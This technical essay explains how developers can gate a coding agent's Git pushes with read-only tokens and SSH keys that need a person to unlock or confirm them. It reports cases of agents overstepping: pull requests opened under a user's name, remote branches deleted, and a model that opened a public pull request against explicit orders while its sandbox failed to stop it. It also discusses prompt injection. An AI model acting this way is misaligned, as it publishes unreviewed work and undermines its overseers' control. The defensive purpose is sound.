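# Gating a coding agent's repository access with unlockable SSH keys and read-only tokens

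## How a coding agent reaches a repository

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer. Many of those commands run Git, the program most software teams use to record and share changes to their code. Publishing through Git changes what everyone else on the project receives, while reading leaves the project unchanged, so a developer can let the agent read freely but require a person to unlock a key before each publication. Whether this works depends on how Git and code-hosting servers behave, and on what a program inherits when someone starts it from a terminal.

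### Local commits and the shared copy

A Git repository is a folder that stores a project's files and their history. Each entry in that history is a commit, which records a set of changes with a time, a message and an author's name. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Using Git with coding agents* that a clone (a copy of the repository on another machine) includes the full history, so a coding agent can search years of changes without using the network. The agent can also make any number of commits. All of this stays on the developer's disk, and Willison sees little risk in experiments there because Git can undo them.

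The copy that the team shares sits on a server, which Git calls a remote. GitHub is the most popular host for remotes. To fetch is to download the commits that the local copy lacks. Git's *Working with Remotes*, a chapter of the official handbook, stresses that a fetch merges nothing and does not touch the files a developer is working on. (The common command "pull" is a fetch followed by a local merge. For the server it is still only a read.)

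A push sends commits from the local repository to the remote one and updates branches, tags or other references there. A branch is a named line of commits, and a tag is a label on one commit. A push can add work to a branch, create a new branch or delete an old one. It needs write access, and the server normally rejects it if somebody else has pushed to the same branch in the meantime. Willison's reassurance about undoing things applies less after a push, because colleagues may already have fetched the commits, and no command on the developer's machine can change their copies.

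Git keeps a fetch address and a push address for every remote. The two are usually identical, but they can differ, which lets fetching and pushing use different credentials.

### Two routes for Git, and a third for everything else

According to GitHub's *About remote repositories*, GitHub accepts pushes at two kinds of address, HTTPS and SSH. Over HTTPS, Git asks for a username and password when the repository is private. GitHub no longer accepts account passwords for Git, so the developer instead enters a personal access token, a long string that the server issues to an account. To avoid entering the token each time, most people install a credential helper, a small program that stores the token and supplies it to Git.

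To use SSH, a protocol for secure logins, the developer generates a pair of keys, adds the public key to their GitHub account and keeps the private key. The developer's machine proves that it holds the private key by signing with it, without sending the key over the network. A passphrase can lock the private key on disk. Once the developer unlocks the key, ssh-agent, a background program unrelated to AI agents, can hold it and sign with it on request.

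The most relevant difference between these routes is that a token can carry a list of permissions and an SSH key on a user account cannot. The server can therefore accept a token for reading and refuse it for any change, whereas the key can do through Git whatever the account can do. A deploy key, which belongs to a single repository, is the exception. For this reason, the agent reads with a token, and the credential kept locked is an SSH key.

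Pull requests and issues use neither route. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a discussion attached, and an issue is a bug report or a request. GitHub, rather than Git, provides them through a web API, an interface for programs, and its command-line tool gh uses that API with a token. A coding agent that cannot push may therefore still be able to comment in the developer's name or open a pull request from a branch that is already on the server. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that an older-style "classic" token with the "repo" permission gives an AI agent roughly 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and the token covers any repository that is open to the user.

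### Ambient authority

A coding agent usually gets access to these credentials without anyone handing them over, because its commands run as the user. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, breaks a single step into layers. A language model chooses the next action, a surrounding program (the harness, such as Claude Code) carries it out, and the operating system runs the resulting command as an ordinary process. In the lecture's example, one request to fix the handling of empty queries starts six child processes, each with the user's ordinary permissions. The operating system does not distinguish commands that a model chose from the user's own.

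Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning that a program has power because it runs in the user's session, not because anyone granted it that power for the task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, the add-on packages of instructions and scripts that many coding agents load. Skills can access the environment variables and configuration files of the program that runs them. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) say that a coding agent only has to name a resource to act on it.

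For Git, a coding agent inherits the developer's ssh-agent, stored tokens and Git identity, which is the name and email address that go into each commit. An environment variable holds the location of ssh-agent. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends this arrangement because a coding agent started from the same terminal can then log in with the developer's key without seeing it. This protects the key from being copied but does little to limit its use. *Sandboxing coding agents* objects to passing on one's normal ssh-agent because it gives the coding agent access to everything the key can reach.

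In *How are you managing git & gh access with Agents?*, the developer Ryan Swift writes that his coding agents had the same access to GitHub as he did. Without his realising it, they opened a few pull requests under his name on other people's projects before he or anyone else had reviewed them. Nothing broke, but he was embarrassed and had wasted some maintainers' time.

Coding agents inherit a developer's credentials less uniformly than his account might suggest. In *Agent cannot run git push or other authenticated commands*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that pushes that worked in the normal terminal failed when the coding agent ran them, apparently because its commands ran without the SSH credentials. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, runs the cloud sessions it hosts in isolated virtual machines with controls on network access. An agent can also have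 access that the developer has overlooked. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a developer who had switched off ssh-agent forwarding to a remote machine and assumed that was enough. An AI agent running there continuously could still access his repositories whenever his editor was connected, through the editor's own credential helper. Checking one setting is therefore not enough to establish what a coding agent can reach, and a developer has to check every credential on the machine where it runs.

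### Mistakes, injected instructions and excess of zeal

Ambient authority does no harm while the coding agent does what its user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the departures by cause: honest mistakes, prompt injection and what the company calls overeager behaviour. (It adds a model that pursues goals of its own, which it did not see in practice at the time of writing.)

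A mistake means the coding agent has misjudged what an action affects. For example, it might think a shared branch is its own and overwrite a colleague's work with a push.

Prompt injection is text that a coding agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the user's request and the contents of files as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts the model should obey. Such text can appear in many places in a project, and Bouras and colleagues list the README file, instruction files that load automatically, skill files, comments in source code and the output of commands. Any contributor to the repository can write in most of them.

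Overeager behaviour is harder to define, because the coding agent has understood the goal and is trying to reach it. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, and the coding agent deleted branches on the remote when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic classifies this as excess initiative but also refers to a misinterpreted instruction, and it could equally be called a mistake.

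OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a clearer case, in which an internal model built to work unattended for long periods published something it should not have. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request on the public repository. Its sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, did not stop it.

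OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the approach, and six successive record submissions cite it. After this and similar incidents, the company paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. All of this is the company's own account. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September with six reports, sets out a standing procedure for disclosing such cases.

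In the speedrun case, the model followed the contest's ordinary rules, written for ordinary entrants, over an explicit order from the people running the model. The effect resembles that of a prompt injection, though nobody had planted the text.

### An instruction is not an access control

Developers often rely only on a line such as "never push without asking" in a project's instruction file. The line is worth including because it probably prevents many unwanted pushes, but it depends on the model's interpretation of what it should do, which fails in all of the cases above. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for permission checks outside the model, attributes the problem to coupling the model's decisions with ambient authority, which turns a failure to follow instructions into a security breach. A coding agent also can't be relied on to choose a less privileged tool when it has a more privileged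 one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 AI agents picked a tool with more privilege than the job needed in over 30 percent of cases.

The alternative is to enforce the limit where the model's judgement cannot affect it. Bouras and colleagues tested this on small Python repair jobs, with injected instructions placed in project files and command output. Their mechanism is a check outside the model that compares every action with permissions fixed before the coding agent reads any project file. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 runs with the check and in 33 to 47 of 75 without it, depending on the baseline. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs with the check and 68 to 72 without it, so the check had little effect on useful work. The mechanism's designers ran the test themselves and used only five tasks, so the exact ratio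 is not very reliable. The reason for the improvement is still sound, because the check does not depend on the model recognising malicious text. The designers acknowledge that an injection can still misuse any permission the agent legitimately holds.

Harnesses have their own approval gates, which hold an action until it is permitted, but the approver is now sometimes a model instead of a person. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that 279 of 597 achievable outcomes needed a second party's agreement in its Ask and Auto modes. That party is the user in Ask and another language model in Auto. In Full Access mode, no outcome needed a second party. In Claude Code, a classifier replaces the prompts by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's earlier description of that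 mode lists a push to the session's working branch among the actions the classifier allows. A developer who keeps the default settings may never see a push happen. If a person is to decide, the approval has to be attached to something other than the harness, and the credential is the obvious candidate.

### The two-credential design

The design gives the coding agent one credential for reading and keeps the credential for writing locked. The agent fetches over HTTPS with a read-only token and uses the same kind of token for the web API. The server refuses any change attempted with these tokens. Pushes go over SSH with a key that a person must first unlock with a passphrase, a fingerprint or a touch on a hardware key. Swift adopted a version of this after his stray pull requests. Fetches run silently over HTTPS, each push requires the passphrase for a dedicated SSH key, and gh uses a read-only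 token, so the server now rejects attempts to open a pull request.

| Operation | Credential | Human act required | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files and commit locally | None | None | Nobody |
| Fetch | Read-only token over HTTPS (none for a public repository) | None | The server, which refuses the token for any push |
| Read pull requests and issues | Read-only token through the web API | None | The server, which refuses the token for any change |
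| Push | Locked SSH key | Unlock the key | The developer's machine or the hardware key; the server then checks the account's write access |
| Open a pull request or comment | None that the coding agent holds | The person does it | The server |

As the last column shows, the server enforces the token's limit, so nothing that goes wrong on the developer's machine can lift it. Only that machine, however, enforces the passphrase requirement. When a push arrives with a valid signature from the SSH key, the server cannot determine whether the person who unlocked the key intended that push, or any push at all. Both controls also depend on removing the old credentials, because a writable token left in a credential helper lets the coding agent push as before.

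## How an SSH key is locked, unlocked and used

An SSH private key is usually a file in the developer's home directory, and a passphrase locks it by encrypting it. In the simplest case, unlocking the key means decrypting it. Depending on the setup, the decrypted key may exist only as long as one login takes, or ssh-agent may keep it in memory for days, in which case a single unlock lets a coding agent push any number of times.

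Programs have exchanged messages with ssh-agent for decades, but the Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for those messages only in May 2026, as RFC 9987, *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026). Damien Miller is a developer of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software. The RFC Editor (2026) lists revision 16 of his draft, *SSH Agent Protocol* (2026), as the source of the text. In that draft, Miller explains that popular SSH programs had implemented the protocol for years and that he set out to describe it as it already worked. The standard therefore changed little for users, but it specifies how ssh-agent, or any program that replaces it, must respond to a request for a signature.

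### One login, step by step

ssh-agent holds no keys when it first starts. The developer adds one with the command ssh-add, which reads the key file, asks for the passphrase and sends the decrypted key to ssh-agent through a socket, a channel for messages between programs on the same machine. The private key crosses the socket this once. It never crosses during a login, and the standard protocol has no message for handing a private key back.

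When a coding agent runs `git push` to an SSH address, Git starts the client program, `ssh`, which opens an encrypted connection to the server. The server then requires proof that the client can use a private key belonging to an account.

To supply that proof, ssh first has to find ssh-agent's socket, whose location it reads from the inherited environment variable SSH_AUTH_SOCK. On Linux and macOS the location is a file system path, and on Windows a named pipe usually takes the socket's place. The path matters when a coding agent runs in a sandbox. OpenSSH used to put its sockets in /tmp, which many restricted programs can still reach. In release 10.1, OpenSSH (2025) moved them to a folder in the user's home directory so that access to /tmp would no longer let a program use the keys. A sandbox that hides the home directory but exposes /tmp may therefore block use of the keys with release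 10.1 but allow it with older releases.

Next, ssh requests a list of keys from ssh-agent. ssh-agent returns the public half of each key it makes available to that client, along with a comment such as the owner's email address. ssh offers these public keys to the server until the server accepts one.

ssh then sends ssh-agent a signing request, which contains the chosen public key, the data to sign and some flags. The data include an identifier for the current connection, so the signature is useless for any other login. ssh-agent signs with the matching private key and returns only the signature. ssh passes it to the server, which checks it against the public key and completes the login.

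If ssh-agent does not sign, it returns the same generic failure message whether it lacks the key or a person has just declined the request. Miller (2022) noted in *SSH agent restriction* that the reasons for a refusal appeared only in debug logs, which are hidden by default. This makes faults harder to trace. A coding agent may also mistake its user's refusal for a technical problem and try to fix it, so it is worth adding a line to the project's instruction file telling the agent to stop and ask when a push fails.

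Once the login succeeds, ssh closes its connection to ssh-agent. Another push normally requires a new connection to the server and a new signature. But with multiplexing, an OpenSSH feature that lets several sessions share one connection, only the first session has to log in. A developer who wants to decide whether to allow each push should therefore leave multiplexing off for the Git server.

### Limits on a loaded key

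By default, a key stays loaded until ssh-agent exits or somebody removes the key. The *ssh-agent* manual page from OpenBSD, the operating system project that develops OpenSSH, gives the default maximum lifetime as "forever". RFC 9987 defines two limits that a client can attach to a key when loading it, a lifetime and a confirmation requirement. It also defines a separate lock for ssh-agent as a whole. OpenBSD's *ssh-add* manual page describes the matching options.

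With `ssh-add -t 10m`, ssh-agent deletes its copy of the key ten minutes after loading, whether or not anyone has used it, and the next login needs the passphrase again. Until then, any program that can reach ssh-agent's socket can obtain as many signatures as it requests. A developer who loads the key to push one reviewed branch therefore also unlocks it for a coding agent working in another window. A shorter lifetime makes an unwanted push less likely but does not restrict the key to the push the developer intended.

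`ssh-add -c` makes ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each signature. A helper program, ssh-askpass, opens a dialog, and the user accepts or declines without retyping the passphrase. This comes much closer to an approval gate, because a second push needs a second confirmation. The user can still approve a request by mistake. Miller observed in 2022 that the dialog could not name the server being logged in to, and that an attacker who knows when a user is likely to connect can get a request approved fairly easily. He also wrote that people seldom used either key lifetimes or confirmation.

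If the program at the socket does not support a limit that ssh-add requests, it must refuse the key. A developer who asks for confirmation from a program that cannot provide it therefore gets an error instead of an unrestricted key. Under the RFC, adding the same key again should replace the old limits with the new ones, so a developer who reloads a key with plain ssh-add out of habit removes the confirmation requirement.

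`ssh-add -x` locks all of ssh-agent with a passphrase the user chooses at that moment, and `ssh-add -X` unlocks it with the same passphrase. While locked, ssh-agent must refuse at least all signing requests. The keys stay in memory, and unlocking makes them usable again on the same terms as before. This suits a developer who is leaving the desk while a coding agent keeps working. It is a clumsy way to control individual pushes, because locking also blocks the developer's other SSH logins and unlocking restores every program's access to all the keys at once.

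The lock also had a flaw until August 2026, when OpenSSH (2026) fixed it in release 10.5. It affected forwarding, which lets programs on a remote machine use the ssh-agent on the developer's computer. Help Net Security's *Locking your ssh-agent exposed local-only keys until OpenSSH 10.5* (2026) explains that a locked ssh-agent rejected the message identifying a connection as forwarded, and afterwards treated the connection as local. Remote programs could then use keys that the owner had restricted to particular destinations. Anyone who uses the lock with forwarding should run 10.5 or later.

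Those destination restrictions come from another option, `ssh-add -h`, which OpenSSH introduced in release 8.9 as an extension to the protocol. A key loaded with `ssh-add -h git@github.com` can log in to GitHub from the machine where ssh-agent runs, and ssh-agent refuses to sign a login to any other server. The developer's machine must already have GitHub's host key, the public key that identifies the server, on its list of known hosts. The option limits which servers a misused key can reach but does not affect whether a push to GitHub needs approval. As of Miller's 2022 description, a key restricted this way could not sign commits, because ssh-agent can check the destination only in login requests. A developer who signs commits over SSH would then need a separate signing key.

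In an emergency, `ssh-add -D` removes every key from ssh-agent. The RFC advises honouring this request even from clients that are allowed to do nothing else, so that a user can always withdraw the keys quickly. A coding agent with access to the socket can therefore probably delete the keys too. The developer would then have to do some retyping, but the deletion would not publish anything.

### From a passphrase to a touch

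The most direct way to unlock a key is without ssh-agent. ssh reads the encrypted key file, prompts for the passphrase, decrypts the key in its own memory, signs the authentication request with it, and later exits. The key doesn't stay unlocked afterwards, so each push needs the passphrase again. Swift wanted this behaviour when he gave his pushes a dedicated key with a passphrase.

If the developer's SSH configuration turns on AddKeysToAgent, ssh adds a key to ssh-agent after the developer unlocks it, so all pushes after the first can use the key without the passphrase being typed again. If the coding agent's harness controls the terminal where the developer types the passphrase, the passphrase passes through the harness. Pushing from a separate terminal or using a passphrase prompt that opens in its own window avoids this.

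One of the two main purposes of ssh-agent is to spare people from typing a long passphrase at every login, which most find tiresome. They load the key once, often at the start of the day, and forget about it. This is sensible for a person working alone at a keyboard, but it gives almost no control over a coding agent after the first unlock, because the coding agent can push hours later without any human action.

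Confirmation at each use lies between these two. The developer types the passphrase once, when loading the key with `-c`, and then approves each signature with a click or a keystroke. The key file still needs a good passphrase, because confirmation applies only to requests that go through ssh-agent. Confirmation also requires a working ssh-askpass and somewhere to show its dialog, which a server without a screen may not have.

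Some programs, such as the password manager 1Password and the Mac application Secretive, replace ssh-agent at the socket and ask for a fingerprint instead. They answer the same list and signing requests, so ssh works with them as it does with ssh-agent. Secretive creates its keys inside the Secure Enclave, a part of the Mac's hardware that signs without releasing the key, and the user chooses whether each key needs a fingerprint. 1Password keeps keys in its encrypted vault, from which the owner can export them, and its settings determine how long one approval lasts.

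A hardware security key moves the signing to a separate device, such as a YubiKey, which usually plugs into a USB port. These devices follow a family of standards called FIDO. The device normally requires a physical touch for each signature, according to OpenBSD Handbook's *Use FIDO Security Keys with OpenSSH*. A private key file still exists on the computer, but it holds only a key handle. *Easily Using SSH with FIDO2/U2F Hardware Security Keys* describes the handle as, in effect, an encrypted SSH private key that only that device can decrypt. The device signs internally, so the computer never has the decrypted key. A login needs both the file and the device. The owner can add a passphrase to the file, or set the key to require a PIN or fingerprint as well as the touch. Nobody can back up such a key, so it is prudent to register a second device with the server in case the first goes missing.

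GitHub accepts these keys and requires a tap for every remote operation, including fetch, pull and push, according to its announcement *Security keys are now supported for SSH Git operations*, which predates the end of password logins for Git. Clients can cache a passphrase but not a tap. Local work such as merging or creating a branch needs no tap. GitHub's stated purpose was to prevent malware from starting a remote operation without the user's approval.

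Fetches require a tap, as pushes do, because the SSH login is the same for both and finishes before Git requests a read or a write. With only a hardware key, a coding agent could not fetch from GitHub over SSH while its user was away. A developer who had to tap for every routine fetch would also have little reason to think about any particular tap. Fetching over HTTPS with a read-only token solves both problems, and nearly all the remaining taps are for pushes.

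Software on the computer cannot supply the touch, which is the device's main advantage over an on-screen dialog. The user can still touch the device for the wrong request, and Miller considers the touch only a little better than a dialog in that respect.

The touch requirement is partly a setting in the local key file. Since release 10.5, OpenSSH's key-management tool has let users turn this setting on or off for an existing key while changing the passphrase. GitHub requires the touch even though a device can be configured to sign whenever it is plugged in. The touch is therefore unusual among the forms of unlock, because the server can help enforce it. Developers who use another Git host would need to check whether it also requires the touch.

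Requiring a touch or PIN for one key adds little protection if the account also accepts a key with weaker requirements. ssh tries the available keys in turn, and Help Net Security reports that release 10.5 puts hardware keys that need no touch ahead of those that need a PIN or a fingerprint. If an ordinary key is already loaded and GitHub accepts it, the push can go through without anyone touching the device. GitHub suggests removing older SSH keys from the account for stronger protection. Release 10.5 also added the `-Z` option, and `ssh -Z git@github.com` prints the keys that ssh will try, in order.

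### Copying a key as against using it

Someone who copies a private key in usable form can log in from any machine until the owner removes the matching public key from the server. A program that can only use the key through the developer's ssh-agent depends on the key being available there, so the developer can prevent further use by cutting off the program's access to the agent.

ssh-agent exists mainly to prevent the copying. In the RFC, Miller gives the primary design aim as stopping an attacker with unprivileged access to ssh-agent from obtaining the keys in it. He acknowledges that the attacker may still be able to use them, for example when their owner loaded them without a confirmation requirement.

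The ssh-agent protocol has no authentication, so a client that can reach the socket can usually get a signature without logging in or stating its purpose. The operating system has to protect the socket, through permissions on the socket file or a check on which user is running the client. These measures keep other users out, but they don't stop a coding agent that runs as the developer, as it normally does. OpenBSD warns in its manual that the administrator account, or another process of the same user, can easily abuse the socket.

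A coding agent can push with an SSH key that it can use but not read, so hiding the key from it does not stop an unwanted push. To stop one, the developer must either require a human action for each signature or keep the ssh-agent socket out of the coding agent's reach, perhaps by giving it a separate ssh-agent.

A smart card can make a private key hard to copy without preventing other programs from using it. When ssh-add loads keys from a card, it can pass the card's PIN to ssh-agent. Typically, only the public keys enter ssh-agent and the card does the signing, so the private key is about as hard to copy as one on a touch-operated device. But unless the card requires a further step for each signature, any program that can reach ssh-agent's socket can use the key while the card stays connected and the key stays loaded.

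Limiting a key's use also helps a little against copying. Signing can leak information about a private key through small differences in timing or power consumption, and an attacker who can request unlimited signatures can collect many measurements. Requiring confirmation limits the attacker to signatures that a person approves. Miller recommends that ssh-agent programs use cryptographic code that resists this leakage and prevent other processes from reading their memory.

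Forwarding needs care when a coding agent runs on a rented server or in a remote development environment. The private keys stay on the developer's machine, but any program along the connection that can access the forwarded socket can request signatures. Miller advises that SSH software should not forward by default, and that users should forward only to machines they fully trust. He notes that without additional controls, users can only forward everything or nothing. A destination restriction such as the GitHub one above allows logins to GitHub from the developer's own machine but blocks all logins through the remote one. This works only if the developer's SSH software reports the forwarding to ssh-agent, as current versions of OpenSSH do.

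The table compares the ways of unlocking a key under both kinds of protection. It assumes that the key file has a strong passphrase where one applies, and that the coding agent can reach the socket.

| Form of unlock | Human act | Can a program copy the key? | Does it work with nobody present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase at each use, no ssh-agent | Type the passphrase for every login | Only the encrypted file | No |
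| Key loaded once per session | Type the passphrase once | Only the encrypted file; ssh-agent does not hand over the decrypted key | Yes, until the key expires or someone removes it or locks ssh-agent |
| Key loaded with confirmation | Type the passphrase once, then approve each signature | Only the encrypted file; ssh-agent does not hand over the decrypted key | No |
| Fingerprint-gated program | Give a fingerprint | Not through the socket; the owner can export a key from 1Password but not from Secretive | Only while an earlier approval lasts |
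| Hardware security key with touch | Touch the device for every login | Only the key handle, which is useless without the device | No |

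## What one approval covers and what the person sees

When a developer approves the use of an SSH key, the approval usually covers more than the push they have in mind. Settings can greatly limit how long the approval lasts and which programs can use it, but they can't restrict it to particular commits, because an SSH login contains no information about commits.

### Which programs can use the key

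1Password prompts the user for approval when an application first requests a key, whereas the standard ssh-agent lets any program that reaches its socket use a loaded key. The application is whatever the SSH command ran from, such as a terminal, a code editor or a graphical Git client. Approving the request opens a session for that application and key, and the application's later SSH commands with that key need no approval until the session ends.

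In an example from 1Password's documentation, a developer runs `git pull` in a terminal and approves the request. When they then run `git push`, no prompt appears, because the session already covers it. This is convenient for a person who types both commands, but if a coding agent is working in the same terminal, approving the read also lets the agent write. In the two-credential design, the pull goes over HTTPS and never opens a session. The developer's own first push still opens one, and a coding agent can then push without a prompt.

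By default, an approval covers the application "including all of its subprocesses", meaning the programs it starts and any programs they start in turn. When a developer runs a coding agent from a terminal, the terminal starts a shell, the shell starts the agent, the agent starts Git, and Git starts ssh. An approval for the terminal therefore covers all of them. The prompt is also likely to identify the terminal whether the developer or the agent ran the command, so the developer can't rely on it to tell which of them is requesting the key.

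Many editors and graphical Git clients run `git fetch` in the background, often by default, which 1Password warns can cause unexpected prompts. A developer who approves such a prompt to get rid of it opens a session for the whole editor, including any coding agent in its built-in terminal.

1Password has two stricter settings, and every prompt has a checkbox that extends the approval to all applications. The table shows whether a coding agent could use the key without a new prompt after the developer approves a request from one terminal tab.

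| Setting | Coding agent in the same tab | Coding agent in another tab of that terminal | Coding agent in another application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each new application (default) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask for each new application and terminal session | Yes | No | No |
| Ask for each new request | No | No | No |
| "Approve for all applications" ticked on the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The terminal-session setting helps only if the developer keeps the coding agent in one tab and pushes from another. Ticking the checkbox lets every process under the developer's user account use that key for the rest of the session, limited only by the socket's file permissions. The key is then about as exposed as it would be in the standard ssh-agent, so the box is best left unticked.

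When SSH agent forwarding is used with a remote machine, 1Password prompts for each key separately, so approving one key for a coding agent there does not let it use the others.

1Password also tries to hold back prompts from applications that are not in the foreground. It puts a dot on its icon instead, and the user has to open the waiting request from a menu. If a coding agent tries to push from a background window, the developer may therefore see only the dot. If the developer is typing in the same terminal application, the prompt can appear immediately, and that is when they are most likely to think their own command caused it.

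### How long the key stays usable

By default, 1Password discards approvals when it locks. The user can instead have it keep them until it quits, or for 4, 12 or 24 hours. With a timed setting, approvals survive locking. 1Password does not keep the private keys in memory while it is locked, so a request during that time prompts the user to unlock the application, but not to approve the key again. If the developer has since unlocked 1Password for another reason, such as logging in to a website, a coding agent in an approved terminal can therefore push without further human action.

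Secretive, the Mac application that keeps keys in the Secure Enclave, lets the user choose at the prompt to keep an approval active for some time. *remote commit signing* (2026), a developer's account of supervising Claude Code from other devices, warns that Secretive signs silently during that period and recommends keeping it short. The developer also points out that a Secretive key created without the "Requires Authentication" option always signs silently for any of the user's processes. The option cannot be added later, so anyone who missed it has to create a new key.

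An approved key can stay usable for much longer than necessary. Suppose a developer makes three pushes in an afternoon and each needs the key for 10 seconds, 30 seconds in all. Ten seconds is a generous estimate, since ssh needs the key only for a signature at login. If the developer approves the key once for four hours, it is usable for 14,400 seconds, 480 times as long as the pushes need. If they instead load it with `ssh-add -t 5m` before each push, the three windows total 900 seconds, 30 times as long as needed. If they confirm each use, there is no window, and they permit exactly three signatures.

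At 10 seconds per push, a coding agent could push 1,440 times in the four-hour window and 90 times in the three short ones. These numbers measure how many pushes are possible, not how likely an unwanted push is. Developers open a window when they have work to publish, which is often when a coding agent has just been changing the same repository. A short window may therefore remove less of the risk than the ratio of 480 to 30 suggests.

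In this example, confirming each use also takes no more work than the short unlock windows. Both require the person to act three times for the pushes, and clicking in a dialog is quicker than retyping a passphrase. A window saves effort only when several pushes fall inside it.

Confirming each use also makes unexpected requests visible. If a developer has started three pushes and sees a fourth prompt, some other program is trying to use the key. *remote commit signing* describes an unexpected fingerprint prompt as "its own alarm bell". During an approval window, the same request would succeed without a prompt. Confirming each use only helps if the developer still reads the prompts, which becomes less likely as they grow more frequent.

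### What an SSH login signature contains

Even an approval that permits only one signature does not determine what the coding agent can push. *RFC 4252*, the standard for SSH authentication (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), lists eight fields that the private key signs when a user logs in. The right-hand column shows their contents for a login to GitHub.

| Signed field | Content |
|---|---|
| Session identifier | A value derived from the setup of this encrypted connection |
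| Message type | A code for "authentication request" |
| User name | `git`, for everyone |
| Service name | `ssh-connection` |
| Method | `publickey` |
| Signature flag | True |
| Algorithm | For example, `ssh-ed25519` |
| Public key | The developer's public key |

None of these fields identifies a repository, a branch or a commit. The user name does not identify the person either, because all GitHub users log in over SSH as `git` and GitHub works out the account from the public key. If a developer fetches from GitHub and then pushes to it with the same key, the signed data differ only in the session identifier. That identifier is a hash of the exchange that set up the connection, so a person cannot tell from it what the connection will be used for.

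The fields leave out the operation because, under *RFC 4252*, the server starts the requested service only after it has accepted the login. Git's protocol manual describes the steps that follow:

1. The client asks the server to run a program, `git-upload-pack` for a fetch or `git-receive-pack` for a push, and gives the path of the repository. This is the first time the server can tell which operation the client wants.
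2. For a push, the server sends a list of its branches and tags, with the identifier of the commit that each one points to.
3. The client sends one line for every branch or tag it wants to change, with the current commit identifier, the new one and the name of the branch or tag.
4. The client sends the commits and files that the server lacks. The server checks them and updates its branches and tags.

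The person approves the signature before the first of these steps. The client can also include any number of lines in the third step, so a single approved login can update a feature branch, overwrite the main branch and delete a tag, as far as the server's rules allow. Requiring one approval per push therefore limits the number of pushes but not the size of each one.

ssh-agent therefore has little to put in a prompt. A dialog based on a signing request, as Miller specifies it in *RFC 9987*, could display the key and the user name but not the commits, which are not in the request.

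1Password's approval prompt shows the requesting application and the key. It identifies the key by a shortened fingerprint, a code computed from the public key, unless the user turns on a setting that displays key names. The setting is worth turning on for someone with several keys, since a name such as "GitHub push key" is much easier to recognise, although 1Password then stores the names unencrypted on disk. In GitHub's example for hardware keys, the terminal asks the user to "confirm user presence" and prints the key's type and fingerprint. The command in that example is `git clone`, which only reads, but the same message could appear for a push.

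Software can find out somewhat more by looking outside the signing request. Git starts ssh with the server command as an argument, so the local command line contains the operation and the repository path before the login. 1Password's *Get started* describes an activity log that lists Git commands run in the terminal, such as `git pull`, along with the application, the key and the time of approval. A prompt that included the command would help a developer catch an unexpected push. It still would not list the commits, and the client could run a different operation from the one shown, because the server checks the signature only against the fields in the table. The log is more useful afterwards, for checking whether any command used the key unnoticed.

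### How commit signing differs

Git can also use an SSH key to sign a commit. The signature covers the commit's files, message and place in the history, and changing any of these invalidates the signature. An approval for one signature is therefore tied to exact content, which an approval for a login cannot be.

The developer in *remote commit signing* runs a Claude Code session all day on a Mac at home. While he is out, its signing requests go to the device he has with him, and he approves each one with a face scan on an iPad or a double-click on an Apple Watch. Each approval signs one commit unless an approval window is open.

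Approving a signature does not publish the commit, which stays on the developer's disk until someone pushes it. An unsigned commit can also be pushed unless the server requires signatures. On GitHub, authentication keys and signing keys have separate roles, and only an authentication key can log in. Commit signing therefore records who vouches for a change, while the push gate has to control whether the change leaves the machine.

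An approval tied to exact content does not prove that the person has seen that content. Nobody can review a change on a watch, so the developer has to read it somewhere else first. When he cannot approve requests remotely, he leaves commits unsigned and later signs all the unpushed ones at his desk, through a series of fingerprint prompts. Each signature is still valid for only one commit, but a quick series of approvals is weak evidence that he considered each commit.

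It is also sensible to use separate keys for signing commits and logging in. If one key does both, a Secretive window opened for a commit would probably let a login through silently, since Secretive receives both as requests for a signature from the same key. With separate keys, a developer can allow a longer window for signing commits and still require an approval for every push.

### Limiting the destination and listing the commits

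A destination constraint, set with `ssh-add -h`, lets ssh-agent identify the server, which it can't do in a standard login. During connection setup, the server signs the session identifier with its host key. ssh passes the host key, the session identifier and the signature to ssh-agent, which verifies them. When ssh-agent receives the request for a login signature, it checks that the session identifier and user name in the request match a permitted destination.

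Miller also describes an extended form of login that adds the server's host key as a ninth signed field, which ties the signature itself to one server. The server has to support this form, but ssh-agent can enforce the constraint without it when the login comes straight from the developer's machine.

OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, the specification for these extensions, lets a constraint specify the machine through which the key may be used, and the user name, host name and host keys of the destination. A constraint has no field for a repository, branch or operation. OpenBSD's current manual describes the same limits and notes that keys have no destination constraint by default. Restricting the user name doesn't narrow access on GitHub, where it is always `git`.

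A constraint helps more when more servers accept the key. It adds little to a key made only for pushing to GitHub, because other servers would reject that key anyway. In the example in *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets*, the developer loads a general-purpose key, and the coding agent can then run both `git pull` and `ssh deploy`. If the developer had constrained that key to GitHub, the agent could not have used it to log in to the deployment server, but it could still have pushed to every repository that the GitHub account can write to.

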